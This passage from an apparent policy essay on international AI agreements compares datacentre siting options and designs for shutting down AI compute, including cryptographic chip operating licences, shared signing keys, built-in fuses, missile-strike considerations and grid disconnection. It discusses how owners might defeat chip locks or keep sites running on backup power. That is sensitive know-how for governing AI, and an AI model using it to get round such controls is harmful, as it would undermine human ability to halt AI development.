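A state could instead keep its datacentres on its own territory and build them far from cities. The main argument for this comes from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, Hendrycks and colleagues' theory of deterrence by sabotage. Its name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers avoid war because neither could survive one. The argument goes roughly like this:

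1. A state that gained sole control of vastly superior AI could dominate or disarm its rivals, and one that lost control of such a system could endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals therefore have good reason to stop any project that comes close.
3. They also have the means, because an AI project depends on large, visible and delicate equipment, and on staff and software that spies can reach.
4. Each state expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, so it holds back.

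The rivals would start with espionage, to find out how far a project had got. If it alarmed them, they could move on to cyberattacks, interference with the supply of chips, and physical sabotage. Missile strikes on datacentres and their power stations are among the most extreme options. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation will arise whether or not anyone plans for it, and would prefer governments to stabilise it by stating in advance what they would do and when. Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter, but it still makes sense to ask what kind of site the theory calls for.

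Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing AI infrastructure far from population centres, so that a strike on it would kill few people and put the victim under less pressure to retaliate against a city. They also want rivals to be able to see what goes on inside. Both measures make a strike less likely to turn into a general war. Remote siting also makes the threat of a strike more believable, because a government may doubt that its rival would bomb a datacentre in a suburb.

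Burying the datacentre would work against the theory, which depends on AI projects remaining easy to disrupt. Earth and rock would protect the chips from most missiles and hide much of the activity from satellites. A rival could still disable the site by attacking the power lines and cooling equipment on the surface, but the chips would survive and the owner could repair the damage in weeks or months. A rival that saw the tunnels being dug might also attack before they were finished.

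Remote sites suit training better than serving, because companies prefer to spread serving across many cities. A rule about distance would therefore fit the largest training campuses fairly easily but annoy companies that want smaller sites near their customers.

The owner's government can reach a remote domestic site within hours, and its regulators or police can order the site to stop even sooner. A foreign rival has no such access. It would have to break into the site's computers, recruit somebody inside or fire a long-range missile, which might arrive in well under an hour but would land on the territory of a nuclear power. Building far from cities reduces the number of people a strike would kill, but a strike on a remote site in Montana would still hit a nuclear power's territory, while a strike on one in Mongolia would not.

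On the other hand, only the owner's government could realistically seize a datacentre in Montana. The rival could destroy the chips but not take them, so it would have less to gain from attacking early. For a state that worries more about theft than about war, this may be reason enough to build at home.

### Ordinary sites under monitoring

Most large datacentres already exist, and moving them would take years. MIRI's draft treaty would leave them where they are. It would require states to bring nearly all AI chips into declared sites, where the owner's government and a new international agency could monitor them. The rule would cover any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025.

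The notes to the treaty on If Anyone Builds It explain how this consolidation would work. Large datacentres could stay in private hands and continue permitted work, such as running old models. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. MIRI thinks governments could locate the large sites in days or weeks, because their size and power use make them easy to spot and intelligence agencies probably know of them already. Moving the smaller groups would take longer, since somebody might first have to build more space.

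Another option considered was for states to declare their sites in stages, with every site above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first 10 days and every site above 10,000 in the next 30 days. That would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give a dishonest state longer to hide chips.

Consolidation makes all three degrees of shutdown easier. Inspectors who know where the chips are can confirm that the owner has switched them off. If a state kept breaking the treaty, the others could also destroy its chips more easily. MIRI's proposal would not require consolidation if governments could monitor and control chips remotely, but MIRI does not think current chips are secure enough for that.

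Plan A treats existing chips in much the same way. *Introducing Plan A* calls the plan's audited datacentres "whitesites" and estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Only what they built afterwards would be located in third countries.

### How far from a city?

MIRI and Hendrycks and colleagues disagree about whether datacentres should be kept away from cities. MIRI recognises that datacentres could be dangerous, but decided not to require any distance from population centres in its treaty. *If Anyone Builds It* gives two reasons: datacentres are often near cities already, and if a state broke the treaty, others could probably shut down its datacentres without much harm to people nearby.

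The first reason is a good one for an agreement that has to work soon, because a government that wants to halt AI development within weeks cannot wait for companies to rebuild in the desert. Location also matters less for a treaty that stops most of the dangerous work from the start, because the other parties would expect to attack very rarely.

The second reason depends on how the datacentre is shut down. Switching off the power to a building harms nobody nearby, and a precise strike on a substation or a cooling plant might kill very few. The strikes in the Gulf support MIRI here, because modest damage was enough to stop a datacentre. But a state that had decided to defy the treaty would presumably defend its datacentres, and an attacker that had to be sure of destroying every chip would use bigger weapons and strike more than once. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, and its owner could not realistically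 ask nearby residents to leave each time relations with China got worse.

Besides the deaths from a strike on Northern Virginia, Kokotajlo worries that missiles landing just outside Washington might look like the start of an attack on the government, even if they hit only a datacentre. The president would have minutes to decide how to interpret them. A datacentre's distance from a capital or a nuclear base may therefore matter more than its distance from an ordinary city.

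A reasonable compromise would be for the parties to leave existing datacentres where they are, under monitoring, and agree to build any new training campus above a certain size some distance from cities, capitals and nuclear forces. The largest sites are growing so fast that a rule for new ones would soon cover most of the compute.

### Keeping AI chips apart

MIRI's draft would also have states avoid putting AI chips in the same building as other computing hardware, apart from the ordinary chips that support them, because unrelated machines make it harder for inspectors to work out what the AI chips are doing. The drafters do not insist on this separation. Companies often mix the two now, and *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that separating them might be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site.

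Separation also helps if someone ever has to destroy the site. The strikes on Amazon interrupted all sorts of customers because their work ran in the same buildings. A government that wanted to stop one AI project would hesitate to take banks and hospitals offline with it, and an owner might host them there to deter an attack. If a site contains only AI chips, an attacker can destroy them without interrupting other services.

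Military bases raise a similar problem. The notes to MIRI's treaty mention, but do not adopt, a ban on states treating AI datacentres as military facilities. There are good practical reasons to go further and keep the chips off bases. Armies dislike having foreign inspectors on their bases. They also surround their bases with air defences, which would make a shutdown by force slower and bloodier. And a rival that attacked a datacentre on a base would be attacking the owner's armed forces, who might reasonably conclude that a war had begun.

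Armed forces can use commercial datacentres even if these are built away from military sites. Amazon's Gulf sites were commercial, but the Revolutionary Guard cited the company's support for the American military as its reason for attacking them. If armies run their AI on ordinary commercial clouds, a rival may treat any large datacentre as a military target. An agreement would have to specify where armed forces may do their computing, which they would probably be reluctant to negotiate.

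### Sites run by an international body

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy combines Mutual Assured AI Malfunction with earlier proposals for a single international AI project. States would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would take most of the compute for training and serving advanced AI out of national control and gather it in a small number of secure sites. It would start with existing large training centres and merge them over time. The strategy places the sites in remote areas, for the same reason Hendrycks and colleagues give.

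The organisation would have considerable powers at first. It would develop AI systems, supervise what members did with them, and later return more of the compute to national control under quotas. Its model is the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, through which France, West Germany and four other countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority.

Several parties could stop the chips. The organisation could cut a misbehaving member off from the best models, then from all advanced models, and finally from the computing itself. The members would also have their own remote off switches, which a minority of them (about 30%, in the proposal's example) could trigger together. If all of this failed, any state with the necessary weapons could strike the site. The members' off switches and the military strikes are meant to work even if somebody has captured the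 organisation.

This arrangement gives more parties a way to stop a site than the other arrangements do, and having only a few sites would help an attacker who needed to destroy nearly everything. With a low voting threshold, a minority with a grievance could stop everybody's AI. The proposal allows this risk so that a large bloc cannot shield a dangerous project.

The proposal has more difficulty with physical control of the datacentres, because each one stands in some country, uses that country's electricity and depends on its police for protection. If the organisation begins with existing training centres, many of the largest will be in the US, and an American president could send in troops and take them. The organisation could then forbid access, but the people inside would still have the chips. To deal with this, the proposal relies on the members' remote switches or, if those fail,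 on missiles. If the host country defects, an international site is therefore much like a domestic one, but with more chips.

Spreading the sites over several host countries, none of which could win a race using only the chips on its own soil, would be safer. The members would lose some of the benefits of concentrating the sites, and each host would gain the kind of leverage Mongolia has under Plan A. But if one host defected, the members would lose only that host's share of the compute.

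### Datacentres in orbit

Companies' plans for datacentres in space are serious enough to warrant mention in an agreement. Google announced in November 2025 that it would launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would do AI computing. The satellites would run on solar power and radiate their heat into space.

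The owner could easily shut down such a fleet by sending a command from the ground, but anyone else would find it much harder than shutting down a datacentre on Earth. The satellites run on sunlight, which no utility can cut off, and inspectors can't visit to check whether the chips have stopped. A rival could jam the radio links, but like cutting an ordinary datacentre's cables, this would isolate the chips without stopping them. It could also shoot down the satellites one at a time, but the debris would threaten its own satellites.

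Orbit has some advantages. Nobody works there, no host government can seize the chips, and a large fleet could not hide because governments and amateurs track satellites closely. It may be as good a place as any for an owner to make an emergency stop, so long as the command link still works. But it is probably the worst place for a rival to enforce a shutdown, unless the chips cannot run without the rival's permission. An agreement would have to require that restriction before launch, because nobody will be able to add it afterwards.

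### Comparing the sites

Location matters little for an emergency stop by the owner, who can reach its own datacentre anywhere. It matters a great deal when a rival must be able to shut the datacentre down. A strike is less likely to start a world war if the datacentre is in a third country, but the chips there are within reach of the rival's soldiers and the host's police. Building at home protects the chips from theft, but the rival then has to attack the homeland of a nuclear power.

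If the parties can build a remote switch that both trust, remote sites in their own countries seem like the better choice, because force would then be a last resort. Building in a third country is worth the diplomatic trouble mainly if they can't build such a switch. The times below are rough estimates, counted from the decision to act.

| Site | Who can reach it, and how fast | Risk to life | Who could seize the chips |
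|---|---|---|---|
| Third country | The host within hours; the rival within minutes or hours by missile or drone, and within a day or two by land | Low if the host stands aside, high if it fights | The host or the rival |
| Remote site at home | The owner's government within hours; the rival within an hour by missile, or more slowly by sabotage | Few bystanders, but a serious risk of war | The owner's government |
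| Existing site under monitoring | As for a remote site; inspectors can watch but cannot force a stop | Low if someone cuts the power, higher if a rival bombs a site near a city | The owner's government |
| Site run by an international body | The body and its members within minutes, if their remote switches work; otherwise as for a remote site | Low with a remote switch; a strike risks war with the host | The country where it stands |
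| Orbit | The owner within minutes; a rival would need weeks or longer to destroy a large fleet | Nobody on board, but debris endangers other spacecraft | Nobody, in practice |

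## Building a switch that another party can throw

A government that wants to stop a rival's datacentre from outside faces an owner who controls the building, the cables and the staff, and who can block a command to stop. Chip designers could avoid this problem by making the chips run only if the government renews their permission at regular intervals. The government could then stop the chips by sending nothing, and the owner would gain nothing by blocking its messages. The two sides could also arrange in advance for the chips to be destroyed, so that the government would not need missiles or troops to do it.

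### From export controls to a mutual veto

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, sets out the best-known permission scheme. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed it mainly to enforce American export controls, because smugglers were already getting AI chips past them. Every high-end datacentre chip would contain a security module that stopped it from working unless it had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, but would stop if it learned that somebody had acquired the chip illegally.

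Much of the technology was already in commercial use. Apple's phones contain hardware that blocks unauthorised software, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its datacentres. CNAS proposed introducing the licences in stages, beginning with a software update for exported chips. The next generation of chips would show lasting evidence of any tampering, and the generation after that would resist tampering well enough to reduce the need for inspections.

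Under that proposal the United States and its companies would hold the switch. An agreement between rivals needs the other side to hold one too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests using the same kind of licence to let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI compute. Aarne and Petrie don't expect anyone to use this veto regularly. It is meant to give a state that is falling behind some leverage to persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology. They describe the result as a "less explosive" form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

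Others have since built the idea into larger plans. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes expiring licences in a proposed worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. The codes that rivals would send each other under Plan A work on the same principle. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that new chips should have to prove their location to function, so a chip moved from its declared site would stop working. In September 2026 Scribner reported that existing versions of the licence technology would still need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

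### How a chip operating licence works

The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block would control some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data. The cycle runs as follows:

1. Before production begins, the switch holder generates a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key, which can sign messages, and gives the chip designer the public key, which can only check signatures. The designer builds the public key into the chip's wiring.
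2. When the chip powers on, every security block has an allowance of zero, so the chip cannot do any useful work.
3. Each block generates a random number, and the datacentre's operator sends these numbers to the switch holder.
4. If the switch holder is willing to let the chip run, it signs the numbers with its private key and returns them. A signed number is a licence.
5. Each block checks the signature and checks that the licence matches the number it has just generated, which prevents the operator from reusing an old licence. It then adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
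6. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and the operator requests a new licence before it runs out.
7. If no renewal comes, the allowance reaches zero and the block stops its operation. With thousands of blocks stopping in the same way, the chip can no longer compute anything usable.

The chip contains no secret in this design, so taking one apart would not help a thief forge a licence. The private key needs much more protection. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were lost, the chips would stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping it in specialised secure hardware, with several encrypted backups in different places, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. Separate keys would also let a switch holder warn a rival by stopping, for example, only a tenth of its chips.

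The allowance is measured in operations rather than days, so a "weekly" licence covers about a week's work at full speed. It also resets to zero whenever the chip restarts. A brief power cut would therefore leave the datacentre waiting for new signatures, which is closer to disabling it than suspending it.

The random numbers have to leave the building, and Petrie acknowledges that this might worry owners who deliberately keep their datacentres off the internet. The messages are only around 10 kilobytes, so if the usual connection failed, the operator could send them by satellite or have somebody carry them on a storage device.

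### How long should a licence last?

Suppose each licence lasts a week and the switch holder decides to stop the chips at a random moment. The current licence will have 3.5 days left on average, and 7 days at worst. Whether that is fast enough depends on the breakout time. In the illustrative calculation for Plan A, a project using all the compute available in 2033 would need about two weeks to reach superintelligence, so the chips could keep running for half of that time after the decision to stop them. By 2040 the project would need only 14 hours, and would probably reach superintelligence before the licence expired.

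A daily licence cuts the average delay to 12 hours, which would be short enough for 2033 but still not for 2040. An hourly licence cuts the delay to 30 minutes, but requires 8,760 renewals a year and leaves engineers very little time to fix a fault before the chips stop.

Operators might renew a week-long licence every day, which would give them six days to repair the connection if a renewal failed. But if the switch holder deliberately stopped signing, the chips would also keep running for six or seven days. Any reserve that protects the owner from accidents delays an intended stop by the same amount, so the parties have to decide how much delay to accept in exchange for that protection.

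### Sharing the keys

Under the simplest version of Plan A's codes, each country would sign for the other's chips. If China alone signed the licences for American chips in a third country such as Mongolia and then captured them, it would already have the key needed to run them. The US could prevent this by requiring its own signature as well. China could then use captured chips only if it defeated the lock, and the owner's staff would not need to spend hours wrecking them.

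More parties could share the keys, since cryptographers know how to make a licence valid only if a chosen number of holders sign it. Each extra signature that the chips require gives another party a veto, but also adds another way for the chips to stop by accident. To estimate this risk, suppose that licences last a week with no reserve, and that each holder independently fails to sign in 1% of weeks because of accidents such as a broken server or a missing official.

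If three holders must all sign, the chips keep running through a given week with probability 0.99³, or about 97%. The probability of getting through all 52 weeks is 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21%, so the chance of at least one unintended stop within a year is about 79%. If any two of the three signatures suffice, an unintended stop requires at least two failures in the same week, which happens in about 0.03% of weeks. This lowers the chance over a year to about 1.5%, but it also means that no single party can stop the chips.

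| Who must sign | Chance of an unintended stop in a year | Who can stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| The rival alone | 41% | The rival |
| The rival and the owner | 65% | Either of them |
| All three holders | 79% | Any one of them |
| Any two of three holders | 1.5% | Any two together |
| Any one of three holders | 0.005% | Only all three together |

A rule that any two of three holders can sign is reliable, but it changes who has the power. If the holders were the US, China and an international body, China could stop American chips only if the body also refused to sign, because the US would keep signing for its own chips. The body would in effect have the casting vote, and both countries would try hard to influence it.

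Aarne and Petrie mention a rule under which a signature from any one major state would be enough to make a licence valid. No state could then use the licences to bully another, since all the major states would have to withhold their signatures to disable anybody's chips. This might suit an agreement aimed at smugglers and terrorists, but it is useless for enforcing an agreement against one of the signing states, which could sign its own licences.

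Mutually assured compute destruction requires each side to be able to act alone, so it needs one of the rules with a high accident rate. The holders could reduce that rate by becoming more reliable, but getting the yearly chance of an accident down to 1% with three required signatures would mean that each holder could miss only about one week in 300 years. A reserve of a day or two is more realistic, if the parties can accept the delay.

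The 1.5% figure is probably too low, because one event could affect several holders at once. If a cyberattack or a war silenced all three in 0.1% of weeks, that would add about a 5% chance of a stop each year.

An unintended stop need not be a disaster, because the chips can run again once the signatures arrive and a training run loses only the work done since its last save. The greater danger may be that the owner mistakes the stop for a deliberate one. A government whose datacentres all stopped during a dispute would have to decide quickly whether the other side had broken the agreement or had a server fail.

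### Stopping or running on when contact is lost

A licence stops the chips when they lose contact. The parties could instead choose a switch that lets the chips run until they receive a valid order to stop. Petrie rejects this option because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet.

A switch that stops the chips when contact is lost can halt work that broke no rule, because of a network fault, an attack on the signing service or an unrelated dispute. If the switch lets the chips keep running instead, an owner who wants to break the agreement can cut the cable and continue. For enforcement, the second problem is much worse, because the switch exists to stop that owner. An owner who wants an emergency stop for its own datacentre can more easily accept a switch that lets the chips keep running, since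 its staff can also turn the machines off by hand.

Stopping on silence also helps with what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem", in which a government claims that some of its chips went missing in transit when it really moved them to a secret site. If the other parties can refuse licences for those chips, they have less reason to worry about whether the claim is true.

Designers could also make the switch slow chips down instead of stopping them completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme in which a chip whose licence expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance. That is enough to keep some basic services going, and it would slow a race as much as destroying 99% of the new compute. Destroying that share achieves much less in 2040 than in 2033, so the fallback performance level would have to be lowered as the stock of chips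 grew.

Aarne and Petrie would prefer a fallback that depended on the kind of work. Small groups of chips could always run anything, and larger groups could keep serving models the parties had already approved as safe. Hospitals and businesses could then keep their AI while research stopped. Aarne and Petrie consider this very hard to build into the first versions. An easier alternative might be to require the rival's licence only for chips used in research, provided the chips used for serving could not also do research.

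Any veto of this kind also allows blackmail. A state could refuse to sign until it got better trade terms, and the owner would have to decide before the licence ran out. Aarne and Petrie suggest a majority rule for a related scheme in which the parties sign updates to the rules that chips enforce. If the parties could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the current ones. Licences could be extended the same way, but then no state could veto an extension on its own. With only three large blocs, two could outvote the third.

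### What happens when the owner attacks the lock

The owner may eventually defeat the lock, because it holds the chips, can experiment on as many as it likes, and may have helped to design them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the problems researchers still have to solve.

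Petrie tries to make an attack expensive by putting many security blocks on each chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the operations they control. The design aims to prevent the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, and 10,000 chips would be only about 1% of a site like Colossus 2. The blocks would add little to the cost of a chip, since 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of the area of an H100.

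Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, thinks the space allowed for each block looks tight once designers add the usual protections against sophisticated attacks. But Ansari doubts that a lock needs to be unbreakable. Breaking it should cost companies and criminals more than complying. A state with specialised laboratories could probably defeat the protection on individual chips, but doing the same to many thousands would be implausibly expensive. A hidden weakness added during design or manufacture would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run. Ansari therefore recommends that protection against states follow a standard like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, under which tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find.

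Evidence is useful while the agreement lasts, because it can expose a state that is preparing to leave. After an open break, the other side already knows about the violation and needs the lock to hold. In the illustrative calculation, if every new chip in 2033 stayed locked for three months and then came back into use, the project would take about three months and eleven days, compared with two weeks without the lock. A temporary lock therefore delays the project by roughly as long as the lock lasts, and the other side would have to use that time to do something more permanent.

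A secret way of defeating the lock would be especially dangerous if only one state had it. Aarne and Petrie point out that this state could free its own chips and then refuse to sign for everyone else's. Its rivals would lose their compute just when they most needed to respond, whereas under an agreement that relied only on inspections they could start racing at once. This is a strong reason to test the locks thoroughly, and perhaps to let each side keep a modest reserve of unlocked chips, as Plan A does with its cold storage.

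Both sides also need to trust that the lock does only what they agreed. China might suspect that an American chip contained a second, secret switch. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides examine an existing design together, design a new one jointly, or fit two security processors, one made by each bloc, with the device locking if their outputs disagree. Adding the second processor might raise the cost of the security from about 5% of the chip's price to 10%, which seems modest if the owner would otherwise have to put the chips within range of its rival's army. The parties could also take apart a random sample of finished chips to check that they match the design.

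### Destruction prepared in advance

A licence leaves the chips intact, so the parties may also want a way to destroy them. Barnett and Scher list this as an open research question about deterrence by sabotage, and ask what the "palatable and viable version" of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be.

Explosives planted in a datacentre would work quickly, even if the owner had defeated every lock. But an accident or a terrorist could set them off and kill the staff, and somebody has to guard them. An owner that guards the explosives can remove them before breaking the agreement. If the rival guards them, it needs its own soldiers inside the other country's most valuable buildings. A third country could perhaps provide the guards, but that would give the host still more power.

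To be acceptable, the switch would have to ruin the chips without hurting anyone. To work at all, it would have to function against the owner's wishes. One possibility is to build a way to destroy the chips into the hardware. Ansari describes a design in which a separate processor, inside a protective enclosure, supervises the AI chip. If the enclosure detects an intrusion, it erases its secrets and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. The fuses in that design are a response to tampering, but engineers could presumably also let a signed order from the rival trigger them.

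A switch holder could also destroy every signing key, leaving the chips permanently without licences. Petrie treats the loss of all the keys as an attack to guard against, but the holder could do it deliberately. This would require no equipment inside the datacentre and would endanger nobody. However, the owner would still have the chips and might one day defeat the lock. The holder would also find it hard to prove that it had kept no backup, so the owner might reasonably treat the destruction of the keys as another bargaining move.

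A missed signature matters much more if it permanently destroys the chips. If the fuses blew whenever the rival missed a weekly signature, there would be a 41% chance each year of losing all the new chips by accident. It therefore seems wise for a missed signature only to suspend the chips, and to require a deliberate order to destroy them. But then the owner can block the order, which is the problem licences were meant to avoid. The parties could compromise by setting the fuses to blow after, say, eight weeks without a licence. Accidents would rarely last that long, and the two governments would have time to negotiate, but the owner would also have eight weeks to try to disable the fuses.

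The parties could also leave the datacentres as they are and agree to keep them easy to attack. Barnett and Scher compare this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences because they might have undermined nuclear deterrence. A similar agreement might ban datacentres in bunkers or on submarines. Barnett and Scher also suggest that a state might demonstrate in advance that its strikes would hit only datacentres, not cities. This approach needs no new device and no trust in anyone's chips, but it still relies on missile strikes.

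The most promising design seems to combine a licence that can stop the chips within days with fuses that can disable them permanently if talks fail. The fuses should use separate keys, so that someone who stole the licensing keys could interrupt the world's AI but not destroy it.

### The chip makers' objections

Nvidia, which designs the chips in many of the largest datacentres, strongly opposes built-in switches. In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could disable chips that hospitals, air traffic control and other essential services use. He also argued that good security relies on several layers of protection, and that a switch creates a single point of failure.

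Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence damaged users' confidence. Reber also compared a kill switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps after the sale.

Nvidia had commercial reasons to be emphatic. Chinese customers would have good reason to buy from someone else if they believed that Washington could switch off their chips. Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese the week after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over suspected tracking features in its H20 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. American politicians were considering tracking requirements at the same time.

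Supporters reply that the objection covers too many designs. CNAS (2024) had already argued the previous December that built-in controls include both good and bad ones, and gave Apple's Secure Enclave, which protects iPhones and discourages theft, as a good example. Operating licences need no secret access and no monitoring of what the customer computes. Reber objected to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent". A switch that two governments had negotiated in public would be neither hidden nor imposed by one side, although the companies that own the chips might still not have agreed to it.

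The point about single failures is harder to answer. Petrie's thousands of blocks protect against an owner who wants to unlock a chip, but they don't help an owner whose licences stop because somebody has attacked the signing service. Backups, separate keys for each batch and shared signatures would reduce that danger but not remove it, because a switch that can stop most of the world's new AI chips is a very attractive target. A government should accept the switch only if it thinks uncontrolled AI development is more dangerous than an attack on the switch.

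Governments might object more strongly than companies. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that concentrates the power to disable chips, especially because American companies design most of them. Ansari also notes that the IAEA cannot switch off a nuclear plant remotely. Sharing the keys would help, but nobody has worked out in detail how to do it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls winning over the manufacturers "the hard part", but argues that they would at least prefer one international standard to several national ones. CNAS suggested offering them greater market access through a US promise to relax some export restrictions for chips that had the required security. Such an offer might well change Nvidia's view, since export controls have cost chip companies a great deal of revenue.

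### How soon could the switch be ready?

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, rates 20 hardware controls on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Off-switches built into chips are in the third category, "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Remote disablement gets the same technical rating, but Ansari considers it politically speculative. Requiring several parties to sign before a training run can start is speculative even as technology. Nobody has built a prototype, and designers still have to settle how to manage the keys and what should happen if a signatory does not respond. An agreement between rivals would depend most on very similar machinery, which is also its least developed part.

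The most cited estimates of how long the work would take are a few years old. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies could add adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Aarne and colleagues considered a setting where capable states might cheat secretly but would face serious consequences if caught. They estimated that robust mechanisms would take two to five years, and weaker but possibly usable ones only months. Ansari allows another four years after that for the new chips to become widespread enough.

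If serious work began in 2027, robust locks would therefore be ready between 2029 and 2032. Plan A could manage with a roll-out shorter than four years, because it needs locks only on chips built after signing, and those would soon outnumber the old ones. But even a short delay would let a project move much faster if the deal collapsed. If the locks arrived one year after the build-up began, there would already be about five times as much unlocked compute as before the deal, at the scenario's early rate of growth. If the deal then collapsed, a project would need 3.9 months, compared with 12 under full reversibility, even if the locks on all later chips worked perfectly. After a two-year delay, it would need only 1.3 months.

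The parties could avoid this by waiting until the locks were ready before building many new chips, or by adding locks to existing chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that, with strong political support, engineers could probably design and test one version of a supervising processor in under two years and then retrofit it. They warned that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research.

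Governments also have limited time to require locks. CNAS pointed out that a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only those countries would have to agree on a standard. Ansari warns that this advantage will shrink as China builds its own chip industry, and that developing the locks could take about as long as the advantage lasts. An agreement that included China would depend less on this advantage, but would need inspectors in Chinese chip factories too.

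Until the locks are ready, the parties would have to put the switch in the building. Barnett and colleagues include chip kill switches among the datacentre-level controls they consider ready. The owner's staff would work beside the switch every day, so the other side would need inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras to watch it, and probably some control over the site's electricity.

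## Cutting the power

Cutting the electricity stops any chip, even one without a lock, and does not require the owner's consent. But designers of large datacentres expect occasional grid outages and prepare for them.

### From the substation to the chip

Grid electricity reaches a large site through high-voltage lines and a substation, which lowers the voltage. The substation has circuit breakers, heavy switches that interrupt the current. A utility can usually open them remotely, which cuts grid power to the site in a fraction of a second.

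The chips keep running when grid power is cut because an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over at once. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the common designs. Some datacentres use battery units of 2 to 5 megawatts, while others put a battery of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack. A rotary UPS uses a spinning flywheel instead of a battery to keep the power on while a diesel engine starts.

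The batteries only have to last until the backup generators start, so most hold a few minutes' worth of electricity. Running the computing hardware at Colossus 2 (946 megawatts) would take about 79 megawatt-hours for five minutes and almost 3,800 for four hours, which is more than most batteries that utilities have built for the grid can store.

Backup generators usually burn diesel, and operators commonly store enough for a day or two. A litre of diesel yields roughly 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity. If Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle ran all its computing hardware on diesel, it would burn about 260,000 litres an hour, enough to empty nearly nine road tankers. Two days' supply would be over 12 million litres. Police could probably stop such a site within days by turning away fuel tankers. The owner of a training campus might not have bought enough generators to run all its hardware,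 because a training run can resume from its last save.

On-site power plants can run much longer. By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 off-grid gas plants at American datacentres, because a grid connection can take as long as a decade, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). These plants run for as long as they receive gas, and the utility has no breaker to open, so somebody has to close the pipeline valve or go into the plant and shut it down. At Colossus 2, which draws on turbines across the border in Mississippi, officials in two states might have to act.

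The surest place to cut the power is inside the building, between the UPS and the racks, because a break there also disconnects the backup supplies. Many computer rooms already have an emergency button that does this, but somebody has to reach it. To cut the power from elsewhere, the parties have to install a remotely controlled breaker that the owner can't bypass.

| Where somebody cuts the supply | What happens next | How long the chips can run |
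|---|---|---|
| Substation breaker | The UPS takes over, then the generators start | Until the backup fuel runs out |
| Substation breaker, with the generators disabled | The site runs on batteries alone | Minutes |
| Substation breaker, with fuel deliveries blocked | The generators burn the fuel stored on site | Typically a day or two |
| Gas pipeline to an on-site plant | The turbines stop, and any backup takes over | Minutes, or until the backup runs out |
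| Between the UPS and the racks | The chips lose power | They stop at once |

### Datacentres that ran on without the grid

Colgan and colleagues call grid disconnection a weak backstop, partly because backup power kept datacentres running in two recent events when they lost grid power. Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of datacentres, has had three large events of this kind since July 2024. In each, the datacentres' own equipment switched them to backup power after a grid fault, without anyone ordering it.

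The event of 10 July 2024 began at about 7 pm, when a lightning arrester, a device that protects power lines from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. According to a later reconstruction by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, automatic switches at both ends of the line tried three times to restore it, resulting in six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. The grid's protective equipment worked properly every time.

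About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all of it from datacentres. NERC traced most of the loss to a control scheme that counts voltage drops. After a set number within a minute, typically three, the scheme switches the datacentre to backup power until somebody reconnects it to the grid by hand. About 1,260 megawatts left the grid together in this way and stayed off for hours.

The event of 22 July 2026 was more than twice as large. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region, said a mechanical failure took a line out of service at 7:56 am. Datacentres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 megawatts, to switch too. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%, and its operators took nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within limits.

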